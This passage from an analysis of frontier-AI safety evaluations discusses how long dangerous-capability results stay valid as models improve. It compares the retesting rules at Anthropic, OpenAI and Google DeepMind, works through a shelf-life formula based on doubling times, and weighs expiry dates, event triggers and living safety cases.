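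On November 10, five days after METR's report, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as relying on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current ones. On November 9, Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the system card concerns a model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research. It is unclear how much METR's findings influenced the decision, since Anthropic had already warned in an earlier filing that it might soon meet the threshold.

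Acting on a forecast is a sensible way to deal with evidence that arrives late. METR's review of the July models came 113 days after July 15, and by then Anthropic had finished training two more models, according to The Indian Express. A safeguard that started only after an outside evaluator confirmed the danger would have started too late for both new models.

### What makes developers test again

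The leading developers have changed their retesting rules a lot. All three companies below once tied retesting to a fixed increase in "effective compute", the computing power used in training, adjusted for more efficient methods. The later rules come from Anthropic's 2026 policy, the April 2025 revision of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the September 2025 revision of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

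| | Earlier rule | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months of other improvements | A Risk Report every three to six months, with updates in between for individual models |
| OpenAI | More than a twofold increase in effective compute, or a major algorithmic advance | New frontier models, large advances in internal agents, unexpectedly capable updates, and new uses that the old results no longer cover |
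| Google DeepMind | A sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress | New frontier models, and later versions with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance |

Anthropic originally allowed three months between evaluations. In 2024, the company finished one set three days late and said the delay had let its teams improve their elicitation. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work (Anthropic, 2026). The extra time probably produced better tests, but it also allowed twice as much change between them, and progress has since sped up.

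Of the three companies, only Anthropic still has a regular interval in these rules. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the reports cover all its public models and any internal models the company thinks could pose significant additional risks. The February version of the policy required an outside review only if a model was "highly capable", a very high bar, and Anthropic had also significantly redacted the report. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, has also been able to request a review. The Trust had not requested one for the August report when Mowshowitz wrote about that report, but METR reviewed two sections by agreement with the company.

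OpenAI and Google DeepMind rely on judgments about capability to decide whether to repeat tests. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in August, for example, it skipped its self-improvement tests because more general tests showed little change. This saves effort when the general tests are good, but if they miss a change, the company won't run the specific test that could have detected it.

Dropping the compute rules was reasonable. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic, so a trigger that counted only computing power would have missed it. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) had similarly found, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, that much of the industry's recent progress had not needed larger training runs. Effective compute is meant to include better methods, but someone has to estimate how much each method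 is worth, so the measure still depends on judgment.

### A rough shelf life

A simple calculation shows how the pace of progress affects the age at which a result stops being useful. It is an illustration, not a rule that any evaluator uses. Suppose that an evaluator measures an ability on an open-ended scale, such as METR's time horizon, and that the danger threshold is a number on the same scale. The newest model scores a factor of *r* below the threshold, and the best score doubles every *d* months. After *t* months:

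Best score = (threshold / *r*) × 2^(*t* / *d*)

The best score reaches the threshold when 2^(*t* / *d*) equals *r*. Solving for *t* gives:

Shelf life in months = *d* × log2(*r*)

Here log2(*r*) is the number of doublings needed to close the gap. If the threshold is 40 hours and the model scores 10 hours, *r* is 4 and the gap is two doublings. With a doubling time of four months, the margin lasts eight months. If progress speeds up and the doubling time falls to two months, the margin lasts only four months.

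The period for which results hold starts when the evaluator tests the model, so the delay before publication reduces the time left. The table applies the two delays above to a model with a fourfold margin. The delay was about 2.1 months for METR's first joint report, counted from the end of its assessment window, and about 3.7 months for its review of Anthropic's July models.

| Doubling time | Full margin | Left after 2.1 months | Left after 3.7 months |
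|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 14 months | 11.9 months | 10.3 months |
| 4 months | 8 months | 5.9 months | 4.3 months |
| 2 months | 4 months | 1.9 months | 0.3 months |

With the shortest doubling time and the longer delay, readers would have a little over a week before the result expired. A delay that hardly mattered when progress was slow can therefore take up almost all the time a result stays valid.

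The seven-month figure is METR's original estimate for time horizons. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of a later update, reports a doubling time of about three and a half months for more recent models. At that rate, a fourfold margin would last about seven months. The right figure depends on the ability being evaluated. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration on several measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, but warned that progress may not have sped up as much on abilities whose results are harder to verify. An evaluator of biological risks should therefore not simply apply a doubling time measured on software tasks.

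### When the calculation fails

The doubling time describes how quickly developers replace their best models with better ones. A model whose parameters stay the same does not improve at that rate, so its results can hold much longer, as METR's experience with Opus 4.6 showed. But someone could still find a better way to use the model, which would reduce the margin. A 59% improvement, equal to AISI's gain from a larger token budget, would cut a fourfold margin to about 2.5-fold. An evaluation therefore needs two expiry dates, a later one for the tested model and an earlier one for conclusions about its successors.

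The margin can run out sooner than the formula predicts, because the formula assumes steady growth. A single new model could be four times as capable as the last one and use up the whole margin on the day its training ends. Growth can also speed up after the evaluation. If the doubling time falls from four months to two after the first doubling, the fourfold margin lasts six months instead of eight.

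The calculation is also useless if the score is unreliable. Suppose the threshold were 160 hours and the doubling time four months. Using METR's lowest estimate for Sol, 11.3 hours, the result would hold for about 15 months. Using its middle estimate, 71 hours, the result would hold for less than five. By its highest estimate, over 270 hours, the model would already have crossed the threshold. Evaluators would do better to report this range than to choose one date.

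Many thresholds are not numerical. For example, a developer may define one as significant help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. A quiz score of 60% also cannot double, because the maximum is 100%. An evaluator can still explain how far away the danger seems and what new result would change that judgment, but any expiry date for the assessment will be a matter of opinion.

### Expiry dates, triggers and living safety cases

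A fixed expiry date is the easiest rule to enforce. Outsiders can check it from the dates alone, as with the age limits for balance sheets in securities law, and the developer can't avoid a new test by claiming that nothing important has changed. The objection is that any single time limit will be wrong for some models. Six months may be far too long for a developer that trains a new model every month or two, and needlessly short for an old model that hasn't changed. Short deadlines can also lead to poor tests, which was Anthropic's reason for abandoning its three-month deadline.

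Experts who write for governments have found yearly reports too slow. Bengio and colleagues updated the International AI Safety Report in the same year as its first edition. The update cited a study in which the best systems could complete tasks of about 40 minutes in half of their attempts in January 2025, and tasks of over two hours by August. Task length grew roughly threefold in seven months, so a result with a threefold margin in January would have had almost none left by August.

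Event-based triggers avoid wasted tests, because evaluators return only when the model, its tools or its use changes. The EU's Code of Practice combines such triggers with a six-month update. The main weakness of event-based triggers is that the developer usually sees the event first and decides whether it counts. Williams and Freund describe how this went wrong under Anthropic's old policy. By the company's own account, declaring that a model had reached a threshold would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare it. The disagreement over the July models also shows that a developer and an informed outsider can draw different conclusions from much the same evidence about whether the event has occurred.

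The third option is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer updates it whenever new evidence arrives, and a good one states the conditions under which it applies. Anthropic did something similar in 2025, when it argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. According to METR (2025), Anthropic claimed that the assessment also covered future models within a specified scope. A developer would not need a new argument until it had a model outside that scope, but would then need one at once, however recent the old assessment was.

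Outsiders can't review a safety case that changes every week. METR's review of one section took nine weeks and required two versions. If the document kept changing, a developer could truthfully say that METR had reviewed its safety case even though the important paragraph was added afterward. The developer could also keep adjusting the argument to fit each worrying result, and each adjustment might look reasonable on its own. To prevent both problems, the developer would have to preserve every version and mark which one the evaluator had checked.

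These methods work better together. The evaluator could set an expiry date based on the margin and the pace of progress, list the events that would make the result expire sooner, and require its approval for any extension. An embedded evaluator would be especially useful because it could see a new checkpoint or a change in internal use without waiting for the developer to report it. The developer could keep its safety case up to date in the meantime, but only the version the evaluator had reviewed would count as outside evidence.

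Running a full assessment at every expiry would take a lot of work. With a four-month margin and METR's original delay of 2.1 months, evaluators would have to finish testing for the next report before they had published the last one. Light automated tests could reduce the work. Suppose a model scores a quarter of the threshold in January, and the evaluator assumes that scores double every four months, so the result holds for eight months. If the developer's best model still has the same score in April, the evaluator could restart the eight months from then. If the score has reached half the threshold, it doubled in three months, and at that rate it will reach the threshold in three more. METR's first round took about that long from the start of its assessment window to publication, so the full assessment would have to start immediately.
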